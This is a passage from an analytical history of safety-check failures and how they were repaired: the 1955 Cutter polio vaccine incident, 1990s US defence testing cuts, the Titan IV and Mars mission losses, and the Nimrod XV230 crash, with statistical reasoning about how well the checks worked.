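Twenty monkeys, the minimum for a lot under the later rules, received a total of 50 cc. The 2,500 cc test matches the cell-culture requirement regulators introduced after the accident. Before then, manufacturers tested only small samples, according to Time's *Cutter Verdict*.

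These figures assume that one live particle always produces a positive test. Cornfield and colleagues cited electron-microscope evidence that a cell culture might respond to only one particle in 30 to 60. If it responded to one in 60, a 500 cc test would be no better than a perfect test of about 8 cc, and a lot with live virus in 1 dose in 200 would pass about 96 percent of the time.

### The harm

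On 25 April the Public Health Service learned that a child in Chicago had become paralysed about a week after an injection of Cutter's vaccine. Reports of five more cases arrived from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to withdraw the vaccine, and the firm alerted all its distributors within an hour. The government set up a national polio surveillance unit on 28 April.

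The unit's staff eventually attributed 204 cases of polio, 158 of them paralytic, and 11 deaths to the vaccine (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955, *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*). Of the 204 patients, 79 had received the vaccine, 105 were relatives of vaccinated people, and 20 were other contacts.

The recall was prompt, but most of the harmful injections had already been given. *A Summary of Data on Cases of Poliomyelitis* (Nathanson and Hall, 1955) gave the date of the injection behind 194 of the cases, and 170 of those dates were 23 April or earlier, before the first report reached the Public Health Service. Paralysis typically began about nine days after an injection, and Cutter's vaccine had been in use for only about two weeks. Surveillance after release could stop further injections, but it was too slow to replace a test before release.

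Later accounts give very different totals, mainly because they count different things. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributes more than 250 cases to the vaccine. Offit gives 200 people permanently paralysed, 10 dead and 70,000 mild cases, while Georgia Bio puts infections at 40,000. The 70,000 and 40,000 figures are estimates, because most people infected with poliovirus never become paralysed and many never see a doctor. One household study found about one paralytic case for every 710 infections. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the highest figure, 220,000, which is the number of people exposed, including 100,000 household contacts. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* gives 220,000 as the number of infections, which is probably a mistake. The confirmed paralytic cases are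 the best figures for comparing accident rates.

### Five manufacturers under the same rules

The Public Health Service compared polio cases among children vaccinated in the Foundation's school clinics with the number expected from the median local polio rate of the previous five years.

| Manufacturer | Children vaccinated in the clinics | Cases expected | Cases reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 309,000 | 5 | 35 |
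| Wyeth | 776,000 | 2 | 11 |
| Eli Lilly | 2,514,000 | 24 | 29 |
| Parke Davis | 834,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Pitman-Moore | 411,000 | 2 | 2 |

By late May, 59 of the roughly 409,000 people who had received Cutter's vaccine, including vaccine sold through doctors, had developed paralytic polio. That was about 14 per 100,000, compared with 0.4 per 100,000 for the other four firms. Other evidence also pointed to the vaccine. Paralysis began in the injected limb in 43 of 55 Cutter cases with complete records, but in only 1 of 10 Lilly cases. Two of Cutter's eight production batches accounted for 51 of the 70 vaccinated patients whose batch was known, although those two supplied less than a third of the doses.

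The excess of polio cases linked to Wyeth's vaccine was smaller and harder to interpret. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall (1955), in *The Wyeth Problem*, an internal government report, traced it mainly to lot 236. Maryland had 25 reported polio cases from April to late June. Fifteen were linked to lot 236, and six more to a single child who had received Cutter's vaccine. Coincidence could not plausibly explain this pattern in a state with so little other polio, and the three epidemiologists concluded that the lot had contained live virus. The government and outside laboratories tested the lot extensively but never found any.

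### Dropped tests and weak tests

The dropped tests may not explain the whole difference between the safe trial of 1954 and the accident of 1955, because the suppliers and the product had also changed. Parke Davis and Lilly, which supplied the trial, had been working with Salk since 1953, and neither had a clear excess of cases in 1955 under the looser rules. The problems came from firms whose vaccine the Foundation had left out of the trial. After the trial, researchers found that the vaccine's preservative weakened it, and manufacturers had to discard several million doses.

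The best evidence that independent batch testing would have helped comes from the retests of Cutter's vaccine. Government and outside laboratories tested 16 of its 17 lots in several hundred monkeys and in cell cultures, which used less than 6 litres of vaccine, or under 375 cc per lot on average. All six lots linked to excess polio tested positive, as did two others. However, some tests used monkeys treated with cortisone to make them more susceptible, and the work was slow. By August the laboratories had isolated virus from only three of the six lots, and they did not reach all six until late in the year, as Time reported. Routine government testing in April would therefore probably have caught some of the bad lots, but perhaps not all.

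Wyeth's lot 236 shows the limits of retesting, since the laboratories could not find virus in it even when they knew where to look. Time reported that the Public Health Service acknowledged "fundamental weaknesses" in its own safety tests. In June the Service mainly blamed a formula unsuited to mass production, according to the news report *Salk Vaccine*. The Surgeon General found no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners. A court later held the firm liable for the injuries but not negligent, according to the short online history *The Cutter Incident*.

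Better records would have helped as well, at almost no cost in time. Cornfield and colleagues showed why a firm's failures matter when judging the lots that pass. If every lot is equally contaminated and a proportion Y of them pass a test of v cc, then the chance that 1 cc of released vaccine contains live virus is:

P = 1 − Y^(1/v)

If 80 percent of lots pass a 4,500 cc test, the chance P that a cc of released vaccine contains live virus is about 5 in 100,000. If contamination varies from lot to lot, the risk is no higher. A firm whose lots often fail is therefore likely to release some contaminated vaccine, even though every released lot passed. The firms knew how many lots they had discarded, but the government had not asked.

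The statistician Paul Meier argued in *Science* in 1957 that officials had removed safeguards in their hurry, and that independent monitoring might have caught the flaws before distribution. (Georgia Bio's essay summarising the article is by Meier's daughter, son-in-law and former student.) The retests support his argument for Cutter's vaccine, but less so for Wyeth's. Independent batch testing was an important safeguard in 1955, although the available tests were too weak to ensure that every lot was safe.

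### Repair and resumption

On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination while scientists inspected each factory. The government began clearing existing stocks again on 13 May, starting with Parke Davis. It announced new testing rules on 27 May, and on 6 June it cleared about a million doses from Lilly, according to the Press' *Vaccine Passes New Tests* (1955).

Each single-strain batch now had to pass two 500 cc cell-culture tests three days apart, and the combined vaccine then had to pass a 1,500 cc test. Firms submitted samples of every batch to the government. The requirements, previously only guides, became binding regulations. A new Division of Biologics Standards placed a scientist in each of the six firms' plants. The Public Health Service thought that repeating the manufacturers' tests added little safety, so it put more weight on testing during production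 and on making the tests more sensitive.

The stricter rules slowed supply. By early July the government had released only about 1.8 million cc under them, and by late summer 6.5 million children had received the vaccine instead of the planned 20 million. Preliminary surveys in 11 states and New York City found 75 paralytic cases among 2.33 million vaccinated children and 313 among 2.36 million unvaccinated ones, a difference of about 10 per 100,000. If the vaccine would have protected the other 13.5 million children equally well, the shortfall led to about 1,350 extra paralytic cases, compared with 158 from Cutter's vaccine. This is a rough upper estimate, because the two groups may have differed in other ways and supplies might have fallen short anyway.

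By the same arithmetic, vaccinating 6.5 million children prevented about 650 paralytic cases, so the hurried programme probably did more good than harm that year. But officials could have released the same vaccine a few weeks later, after testing every lot. That delay would have done little harm in April, when polio was near its seasonal low. From April to late June, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia reported only 186 cases among 23 million people, and dozens of those were linked to the vaccine.

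Between the rule change in late May and the end of 1955, the government released 37.5 million cc of vaccine, and investigators linked no further polio cases to it. In the spring, 5.4 million people had received vaccine of any brand, and Cutter's had paralysed 61 of them. At that rate, 37.5 million doses would have paralysed more than 400 people. Manufacturers improved their production methods at the same time, so it is not possible to tell from the record how much of the gain came from better testing.

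## US defence and space programmes in the 1990s: fewer testers and standards

In the 1990s the US Department of Defense weakened many checks at once, and most of them stayed weak for over a decade. By contrast, when the government dropped one check on polio vaccine in 1955, it introduced a stricter one within weeks. Many new weapons then failed operational tests after the defence reforms. In 1998 and 1999 the Air Force and the space agency NASA, which had adopted some of the same ideas, lost several expensive satellites and spacecraft. The weapons evidence concerns defects rather than accidents, but a rocket has only one chance to work, so a single defect can destroy it.

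### What acquisition reform changed

In 1986 the Packard Commission, a panel appointed by the president, concluded that weapons cost too much, took too long to develop and contained obsolete technology by the time troops received them. In the early 1990s officials began a programme to fix these problems called acquisition reform, "acquisition" being the Pentagon's word for developing and buying equipment. The goal was to make buying "faster, better, cheaper". Hanks, Axelband and colleagues (2005), in *Reexamining Military Acquisition Reform*, a RAND study, counted 63 initiatives, most launched between 1994 and 1996. Officials seldom tried an initiative on a small scale before adopting it.

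The Pentagon cancelled many military specifications and standards for designing, building and testing equipment, and encouraged contractors to follow commercial practice instead. The reformers reasonably complained that officials had sometimes applied the old standards without adapting them to the system they were buying. But the standards also recorded decades of engineering lessons. The Defense Science Board (2008), whose task force investigated why so many weapons were failing operational tests, reported one military organisation's estimate that 80 percent of its technical handbooks had decayed within ten years.

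Reform also gave contractors more control under an arrangement called total system performance responsibility, in which the government specified what a system had to do and the contractor decided how to achieve it. Some late-1990s contracts did not give the government access to the contractor's test data. In each annual defence act for fiscal years 1996 to 1999, Congress ordered cuts to the Pentagon's acquisition workforce, which included its developmental testers.

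The Army made the deepest cuts, and its developmental test command lost 45 percent of its staff during the 1990s. Between 1991 and 2007, the number of soldiers in Army developmental testing fell from 1,836 to 61 and the number of civil servants from 5,610 to 3,076, while contractors rose from 3,072 to 4,599. The total fell from about 10,500 to about 7,700, so contractors replaced only part of the loss. The soldiers had recent field experience and training as testers, and they brought a user's view into testing while engineers could still change the design. In the late 1990s the Army also made government developmental testing optional for each programme.

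The other services cut less. The Air Force cut its test staff by about 15 percent, but its aeronautical engineering workforce fell by 59 percent in 15 years, and manufacturers took over much of the testing. The Air Force issued about 200 developmental test reports a year in the 1980s and about 50 a year from the mid-1990s. The Navy cut its developmental testers by 10 percent and kept the rest working directly on the equipment.

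In 1999 the Pentagon dismantled its central office for developmental testing, partly to meet staff cuts Congress had ordered, and moved what remained lower in the hierarchy. The independent operational test office survived. The reforms therefore weakened developmental testing, which finds faults while a design can still be changed, much more than the operational testing at the end.

### How reliability growth testing works

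The most important practice to disappear was reliability growth testing, which the armed services had used widely from about 1980 until the mid-1990s. The usual measure of reliability is the mean time between failures: total operating hours divided by the number of failures. Growth testing raises that figure in stages:

1. Engineers draw a curve showing how reliable the system should be at each stage of development if it is to meet its final requirement.
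2. Testers run early prototypes and record every failure.
3. Engineers trace each failure to its cause, which may be a weak part or an unexpected interaction between sound parts.
4. They change the design and modify the prototypes.
5. Testers run the system again to see whether the change worked and whether it introduced a new fault.
6. Managers compare the result with the curve. If reliability has fallen behind, they allow more time for repairs or redesign before the next stage.

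In Pentagon data for 1980 to 1988, programmes using this method raised the mean time between failures about fourfold on average. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the chance of completing a mission of t hours without one is e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time between failures. For a 20-hour mission, increasing M from 50 to 200 hours raises that chance from 67 to 90 percent.

Gains become harder to achieve as testing continues. Engineers often model M as proportional to T^α, where T is cumulative test time and α measures how quickly the team finds and fixes faults. If α is 0.4, a fourfold gain takes 4^(1/0.4), or 32, times as many test hours as the first stage. A programme that starts with a poor design may therefore run out of time and money long before it meets its requirement.

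From the mid-1990s, most development contracts included no robust reliability growth programme. They relied instead on a demonstration test late in development, which could show that a system was unreliable but came too late for major design changes. The board concluded from 35 years of experience that such tests did not produce acceptable reliability unless a strong growth programme came first.

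Some offices lost the staff who would have insisted on reliability requirements. One acquisition centre cut its reliability engineers from 50 in 1997 to 5 in 2007. At another, the first contract for a major system shared by several services contained no requirements for reliability or ease of maintenance. The system's software crashed so often during operational testing that the testers stopped the test.

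Skipping this work did not always save time either. The V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, needed five more years of development and over $1 billion to correct its reliability and maintenance problems.

### Did more weapons fail their tests?

According to the National Research Council, 41 percent of operational tests of the largest weapons programmes met their reliability requirements between 1985 and 1990, compared with 20 percent between 1996 and 2000. A third of the Army's large systems met their requirements between 1997 and 2006, but the published Army series begins after the reforms started, so it has no pre-reform figures.

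The Pentagon also judges whether a weapon is effective (it can do its job when fully working) and suitable (ordinary units can keep it working). About half of the programmes that completed initial operational testing between 2000 and the board's report were judged ineffective, unsuitable or both, mainly because the weapons were unreliable.

These figures fit the view that the cuts did harm, but the timing raises a doubt. Large weapons take many years to develop, so engineers must have designed many of the systems tested between 1996 and 2000 before the reforms took hold. Cutting growth testing partway through development could still have hurt those systems, but could not have caused weaknesses in their original designs. Weapons were also becoming more complex and depended on far more software. Reliability was already poor before the reforms, when 59 percent of tests fell short.

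Another series shows a smaller change. In fiscal 2004 the Pentagon's independent operational test office, known as DOT&E, judged 7 of 14 systems unsuitable, compared with 36 of 126 since 1983, according to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to that year's report. At the long-run average rate, 7 or more of 14 would be unsuitable by chance about 7 percent of the time. A briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, put the share of unsuitable systems since the office began at 28 percent by 2008, so the years after 2004 cannot have been much worse than the average.

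A rough comparison between the services suggests that testers helped, but it cannot show how much. The Navy, which kept most of its testers, ran 264 operational tests between fiscal 1999 and May 2007 and found 67 percent of its programmes suitable. The Army made deeper cuts, and a third of its large systems met their reliability requirements. The two percentages measure different things, since suitability covers more than reliability and the Navy's count is not limited to the largest programmes. The Navy's record also worsened over those years. Most Navy and Air Force aircraft programmes kept reliability growth testing, and many of those still failed.

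The Defense Science Board was cautious about blaming the reforms. It said that acquisition reform had included many beneficial initiatives, and that inexperienced staff and tight budgets would probably have caused the same problems even without most of the reforms. The loss of experienced people and short-sighted attempts to save money might have done more to end growth testing than any reform policy did. Hanks and colleagues did not try to measure how reform affected cost, schedule or performance, so their work cannot settle the question.

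The board's main recommendation was to plan for reliability from the start, because "no amount of testing" would compensate for failing to do so. It also found that developmental tests often revealed unreliable equipment, but that programmes lacked the time or money to correct it before operational testing. In those cases, more testers alone would have made little difference.

### Tighter rules, similar results

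The Pentagon soon reversed its policy. A memorandum of July 2008 required programmes, with immediate effect, to make reliability growth part of design and development. DiPetto (2008) explained the requirement to defence engineers that October in *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*. Officials also began rebuilding the staff of testers and reliability specialists.

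Programmes adopted the paperwork quickly. Among those with test plans approved before July 2008, 55 percent had a strategy for reliability growth, compared with 92 percent of those with plans approved in fiscal 2012 or 2013. But *Reliability Survey of Military Acquisition Systems*, by Bell, Avery and Wells, reported that only 56 percent of systems tested between 1997 and 2013 met their reliability thresholds, with no improvement over the period. The paper analysed annual surveys by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. The 56 percent does not show a recovery from the earlier 20 percent, which counted only the largest programmes.

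Delay may again be part of the explanation, since many systems tested by 2013 had begun development before the new policy. But the survey also showed that some programmes drew their growth curves after DOT&E asked for them and did not use them to manage the engineering. Of the 24 programmes with growth curves, 14 met their reliability requirement in operational testing, compared with 9 of the 14 programmes without them.

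Thirteen of the 15 programmes that had reached a reliability standard before entering operational testing went on to meet their requirement, compared with none of the seven that had not. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance. It does not prove that setting a standard improves a weapon, because reliable systems would meet both the standard and the requirement in any case. It does show that developmental tests gave a useful warning and that officials still sent all seven failing programmes into operational testing.

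### Three Titan rockets

The Titan IV was the Air Force's largest rocket. Three of them failed in a row between August 1998 and April 1999, at a cost of nearly $3 billion. The first exploded 41 seconds after launch because of short circuits in damaged wiring, according to SpaceDaily's *Titan Accident Report Released* (1999). On the second, two parts of the upper stage did not fully separate, which left a missile-warning satellite in a useless orbit. Technicians had wrapped protective tape over a connector that was supposed to pull apart.

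The third failure involved a mistyped number in the software of a Titan IV rocket launched on 30 April 1999 with an $800 million Milstar communications satellite. The rocket's upper stage, the Centaur, used a software filter to keep it from reacting to fuel sloshing in the satellite. An engineer entered one of the filter's constants as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476.

The wrong value reduced the measured rate of roll to zero. The steering software therefore did not correct the roll, and the stage began to oscillate. After the first engine burn, it used almost 85 percent of the propellant for its small control thrusters, and it tumbled during the later burns. The satellite ended up between 549 and 3,347 miles above the earth instead of at 22,300 miles.

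In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson used the accident board's report to trace the number through the checks that should have caught it.

| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| Entering the data | The original electronic file had disappeared, so an engineer typed five values by hand, and a supervisor did not check them |
| Comparison by the filter's designer | The designer compared printouts that showed the numbers in different formats and did not notice the mistake |
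| Quality assurance at Lockheed Martin, the rocket's builder | Staff checked only that the form had the right signatures, having rated this step low risk because it had never caused trouble |
| Lockheed Martin's system test | The laboratory used a simulation file with the correct values instead of the values that would fly |
| Independent verification by an outside firm | One office checked the intended value, which was correct; another ran simulations with default values |
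| Monitoring at the launch site | Engineers noticed odd roll readings a week before launch, but colleagues in Denver assumed that a new flight tape explained them |

Most of the six checks never tested the number that would be used in flight, and the people running each one assumed that somebody else had tested it. The checks were therefore not independent, so they could not be expected to miss only one error in a million, as six independent checks would if each caught nine errors in ten.

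The Air Force had reduced its supervision in the preceding years. It was moving, without a detailed plan, from "oversight", in which its staff supervised the contractor's tasks directly, to "insight", in which they followed the contractor's processes. Since 1994 it had more than halved the software-monitoring support it bought from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit engineering adviser. No government employee worked full-time on the Centaur software, which the programme office considered mature and stable. Managers had also greatly reduced the engineering staff at the launch site and left the remaining engineers to decide for themselves which readings to watch.

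A better-staffed launch site might have recognised the bad readings as an error. But the most reliable safeguard was a simulation using the actual flight values. Lockheed Martin and the outside firm both found afterwards that this would have exposed the mistake. Lockheed Martin's laboratory could have run that test, but its engineers did not know this because the knowledge had been lost during a series of company mergers. Staff cuts, reorganisation and a test plan that was incomplete from the start all contributed to the failure.

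In the sharply critical essay *Launch failures*, Eleazer blames Air Force leaders for putting schedules ahead of engineering. The Air Force had wanted to launch four Titan IVs from Florida in under a year, and Eleazer writes that managers overlooked a long history of wiring faults on the first rocket lost. Photographs taken before the second failure clearly showed the misplaced tape, and earlier flights had shown a milder form of the same problem.

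Eleazer also points to commercial rockets that failed in the 1990s after the government withdrew its inspectors, including one lost to a wiring mistake in 1990. However, the essay gives no failure rate because it omits the number of successful commercial launches. It also describes three Atlas rockets that failed in 1980 and 1981 under government management.

Lockheed Martin's own review reached a similar conclusion about priorities. Warwick reported in Flight International that its 16-member team, led by Thomas Young, found an "inappropriate emphasis on cost". The company had recently merged its quality control and corrective action groups, and after the review it agreed to separate them again. The team was not wholly independent, because Young was a former president of Martin Marietta, one of the firms that had formed Lockheed Martin, but its criticism was still severe.

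### The Mars missions

NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" policy was to fly smaller spacecraft more often. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran planetary missions, had traditionally handled one to four flight projects at a time. Within three years it had 10 to 15, and too few experienced managers to run them.

In September 1999 the Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere instead of going into orbit, because Lockheed Martin had supplied navigation data in English units and NASA's navigators expected metric ones. In December NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander and the two small Deep Space 2 probes travelling with it. Thomas Young led the investigation, whose findings appeared in NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000).

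The lander most probably shut down its engines too early. Its legs could produce a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software did not clear that signal before using it. A test of the whole system should have shown the problem, but technicians had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly because of a design error. The project found the wiring mistake but did not repeat the test.

The investigators compared the losses with three recent successes under the same general policy.

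| Mission | Outcome | Money and time | Testing and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Success | Enough; about $250 million, including reused equipment | Rigorous |
| Mars Pathfinder | Success | Enough; about $200 million | Rigorous |
| Deep Space 1 | Success | Too little at first, until NASA reduced its goals and delayed launch by several months | Mixed |
| Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander | Both lost | Too little; about $190 million for both | Significant gaps |
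| Deep Space 2 | Lost | Too little | So weak that the probes were not ready to launch |

The orbiter and the lander together cost about as much as Pathfinder alone but carried roughly three times as much scientific equipment. The investigators judged the pair underfunded by at least 30 percent. Mars launch opportunities last about a month and come about 26 months apart, so the project could not easily take longer. NASA had also fixed the budget, the rocket and the scientific goals. The project managers responded by cutting analysis, testing and flight preparations, and by making less use of the laboratory's own specialists.

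NASA managed the orbiter and the lander as one project, so the comparison covers five projects. The two with the weakest practices lost three missions between them, and the three with better practices succeeded. The sample is small, and the investigators knew how each mission had ended when they judged its management. The physical explanations are stronger evidence, because a proper test could have revealed both the orbiter's data error and the lander's false signal.

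The investigators concluded that "faster, better, cheaper" was an effective approach if properly applied, and recommended that NASA continue it. NASA had never clearly defined the approach, so each manager had a different idea of how much risk was prudent. The investigators accepted the risks of new technology and ambitious science, but not the risks of skipping independent reviews or failing to test a spacecraft as it would fly. They also advised NASA not to launch a spacecraft before it was ready, even if that meant waiting for the next launch opportunity.

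### The launch record after 1999

The Air Force's record improved sharply after the Titan losses. By 2014 it had launched 100 national security missions in a row without a failure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *100 successful launches*. General William Shelton, then head of Air Force Space Command, credited a 1999 review of the whole launch system, chaired by the retired general Larry Welch. Shelton told the magazine that the review had found the Air Force drifting away from proven methods, partly because of acquisition reform and partly to save money.

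Welch's team made 19 recommendations, according to Spaceflight Now's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999). The team called for clear responsibility for each mission's success, more engineering support, and closer government oversight of the rockets that would replace the Titan. One of the main changes, according to a briefing by the Aerospace Corporation (2026), was a single line of accountability for certifying that a rocket was fit to fly.

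Luck probably does not explain the whole improvement. American launches had previously succeeded 94 to 95 percent of the time. At those rates, the chance of 100 successes in a row is between about 0.2 and 0.6 percent. By the rule of three, the record is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent, roughly half the old rate.

The calculation somewhat overstates the case for the restored checks. The historical rate goes back to 1958 and includes the early years of rocketry, when failures were common. The count also begins immediately after a failure, which makes any streak look longer than if it began on an arbitrary date. During those years the Air Force also replaced the Titan IV with the newer Atlas V and Delta IV rockets, so better designs may account for some of the gain.

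According to the Aerospace Corporation, later Air Force reviews first standardised the checks across programmes, then adjusted them to the launch company's experience and the risk the satellite's owner could accept. The lightest tier of checks has made it easier for new companies to compete, while the most valuable satellites still receive the closest scrutiny.

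## Urgent wartime purchases: the Nimrod aircraft and mine-resistant vehicles

The Pentagon reduced its checks in the 1990s mainly to save money and time in peacetime. War gives a stronger reason to reduce them, because troops may need equipment within weeks. British officials call such a purchase an urgent operational requirement. The forces describe something they lack in a current operation, and officials shorten, postpone or skip the usual trials and approvals. The Defense Science Board noted in 2008 that the US Army was also shortening its tests for wartime reasons.

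In 1982 the Royal Air Force (RAF) modified its Nimrod patrol aircraft in 17 days so they could refuel in flight during the Falklands War. Nobody dealt with the fire hazard that refuelling created, and in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and crashed with 14 people on board. In 2007 the Pentagon began buying thousands of mine-resistant vehicles before it had finished testing them, but completed the tests the next year.

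### Refuelling the Nimrod

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, the RAF needed to patrol the South Atlantic from distant bases, but the Nimrod could not refuel in the air. On 13 April the Ministry of Defence asked how quickly engineers could install and prove a refuelling system, according to the Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*. A Nimrod flew with a refuelling probe on 27 April and connected with a tanker the next day, while engineers on the ground tested the flow of fuel. They had cleared the whole system by 30 April. The RAF had no spare parts, so it searched museums and scrapyards, according to Brice's (2022) history for the RAF Museum. One refuelled Nimrod stayed on patrol for 19 hours.

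The engineers tested the system only briefly. An RAF officer recalls on the Old Cranwellians website that Boscombe Down, the military aircraft test centre, cleared urgent equipment "in days, not years". A history on the same site says the wider use of "special trial fits" got equipment into service quickly but left long-term engineering support for later, and that people inevitably cut corners and accepted lower safety standards. One speaker in the site's *Afternoon Discussion Period* had heard that the new hose blocked an escape hatch on the Nimrod and that the crews accepted this.

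The RAF kept the refuelling capability after the war, and British Aerospace fitted a permanent system in about 1989. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister appointed by the government to investigate the 2006 accident, identified this system as one of three design flaws that led to it. He did not include the emergency fit of 1982. Haste therefore cannot fully explain the dangerous design, because the engineers had about seven years to study refuelling between the war and the permanent installation.

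In the mid-1980s, flight tests of a radar version of the Nimrod, which the government later cancelled, showed that fuel could overflow during refuelling and reach a hot pipe. The RAF took no corrective action on its patrol aircraft, according to FlightGlobal.

### The fire on XV230

XV230 had been the first Nimrod to enter RAF service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was flying a reconnaissance mission over southern Afghanistan and took on fuel from a TriStar tanker. Haddon-Cave's reconstruction in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and the account in JPT's *A "Normal" Accident*, a column in an oil-industry magazine, describe the probable sequence:

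1. Fuel entered the aircraft at a higher rate and pressure than it did on the ground, and the No. 1 tank overfilled.
2. A relief valve released the excess through the side of the aircraft. On the ground this fuel would have fallen onto the tarmac, but in flight the wind blew it back along the fuselage.
3. Some of it entered through gaps between the panels and collected in the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment full of pipes on the right-hand side.
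4. The bay also contained a duct carrying air from the engines at about 400°C, hot enough to ignite jet fuel. The fuel probably caught fire at an insulating muff around part of the duct.

The duct was older than the refuelling system. Hawker Siddeley, the original manufacturer, installed it in about 1969 so that a running engine could restart another in flight. British Aerospace added a branch in about 1979 to supply an extra cooling unit. Each change brought hot air closer to fuel, and in-flight refuelling then created a new way for fuel to escape.

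Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling, the crew received two warnings, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke farther back (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). They could not reach the burning compartment, which had no automatic extinguisher. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet.

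Enemy activity cut short the search of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The RAF's Board of Inquiry had photographs and recording equipment but little physical evidence, so it had to infer the cause. British and American accident investigators supported the board's main conclusions. Haddon-Cave considered an overflow the most likely source of the fuel and a leaking pipe coupling the second most likely. The coroner's inquest reached a different view of the source, which Haddon-Cave rejected.

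According to JPT, the Nimrod fleet's fuel leaks rose from 0.5 per 1,000 flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000. Busier flying alone cannot explain this sevenfold rise. The RAF had the maintenance records but did not analyse the trend. Since 2000, it had also been buying seals that swelled on contact with fuel. The defect was discovered in 2005, but the RAF had still not corrected the purchasing specification when XV230 crashed.

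### Why the safety case missed the hazard

From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for British military aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000.

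Engineers building a safety case list the hazards, judge how likely and how severe each one is, and record what makes the risk acceptable. The Nimrod's list included fire from the hot duct as hazard H73, but BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including H73. Haddon-Cave writes in his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that BAE Systems deliberately hid the extent of the unfinished work at handover meetings in 2004.

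The project team then classified H73 as "tolerable" without properly checking the company's work. QinetiQ approved the result without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The checks on the Titan rocket's filter constant had failed in much the same way, with each group relying on work that another had not done.

The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But a long history of ordinary patrols is weak evidence of how dangerous in-flight refuelling is, and refuelling became much more frequent over Afghanistan. By the rule of three, even 1,000 refuellings without a fire would be consistent with a risk of up to 3 in 1,000 each time. There was also a warning in November 2004, when the hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured.

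Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified both the duct and the refuelling hazard and prevented the accident. This is plausible because a compartment with fuel couplings beside an exposed hot duct was an obvious place to look. George Baber, who had led the project team, called the arrangement a "fundamental design flaw" at the inquest, according to Army Technology. As the three organisations carried it out, the safety case took four years and left the accident rate unchanged, although the same exercise done well would probably have lowered it.

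After the crash, the RAF limited the fuel in the No. 1 tank and stopped using the hot-air pipe to the extra cooling unit. Neither restriction required a new design, so the RAF could have introduced both before the crash if it had understood the risk.

### Cuts and reorganisation

Haddon-Cave blamed BAE Systems and the project team most heavily for the safety case, and QinetiQ less heavily. He criticised eight people in those three organisations. He also criticised two former heads of defence logistics, who had overseen the cuts and reorganisation described in the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*.

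After a defence review in 1998, the logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 percent in about five years while supporting operations in Iraq and Afghanistan. Another programme, begun in 2002, aimed to cut staff by 20 to 40 percent. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits and removed a senior level of supervision above the Nimrod project team. The team's leader told the Nimrod review of feeling "abandoned" after that level was removed.

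In 1998 the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety had already reported that the Nimrod force had too few people, declining experience and an ageing fleet. It warned that shrinking resources and growing demands threatened safety. Its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting that September. The inspectorate later disappeared in the reorganisation.

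The cuts help explain why the safety case was so poor, but not how the hazard arose. All three design flaws were in place by about 1989, and the RAF had ignored the radar aircraft's test results before the cuts began. Howard Duhon also argues in the JPT column that investigators find confusion and poor communication after a disaster, but might find as much in projects that went well. Haddon-Cave did not compare the Nimrod with other fleets that went through the same reorganisation without such an accident. The findings about the unread reports and the misclassified hazard are therefore firmer than the broader charge against the ministry's "business" culture, which Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* calls poorly justified.

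Slow procurement also contributed. The replacement aircraft, the Nimrod MRA4, was originally due in 2000 but ran years late. Haddon-Cave thought that without the delays XV230 would probably have left service before the September 2006 accident that killed its crew.

The government accepted most of the recommendations and established an independent Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. Haddon-Cave had also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and having the ministry's own staff write them as short documents that front-line crews could understand.

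### Buying mine-resistant vehicles

Roadside bombs caused about 75 percent of American combat casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (2009), testimony by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Many troops travelled in Humvees, light vehicles whose flat undersides took the full force of a blast from below. Mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs) are heavier and sit higher off the ground, and their V-shaped hulls deflect the blast to the sides.

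Mine-resistant vehicles were not a new design, and Marines in western Iraq had urgently requested more than 1,000 of them in February 2005. Robert Gates, who became Secretary of Defense in December 2006, later wrote that bureaucracy had blocked several attempts to buy them, according to Defense News' *30 Years MRAP Rapid Acquisition Success* (2016). The Pentagon started the programme in February 2007, and in May Gates made it the department's highest priority.

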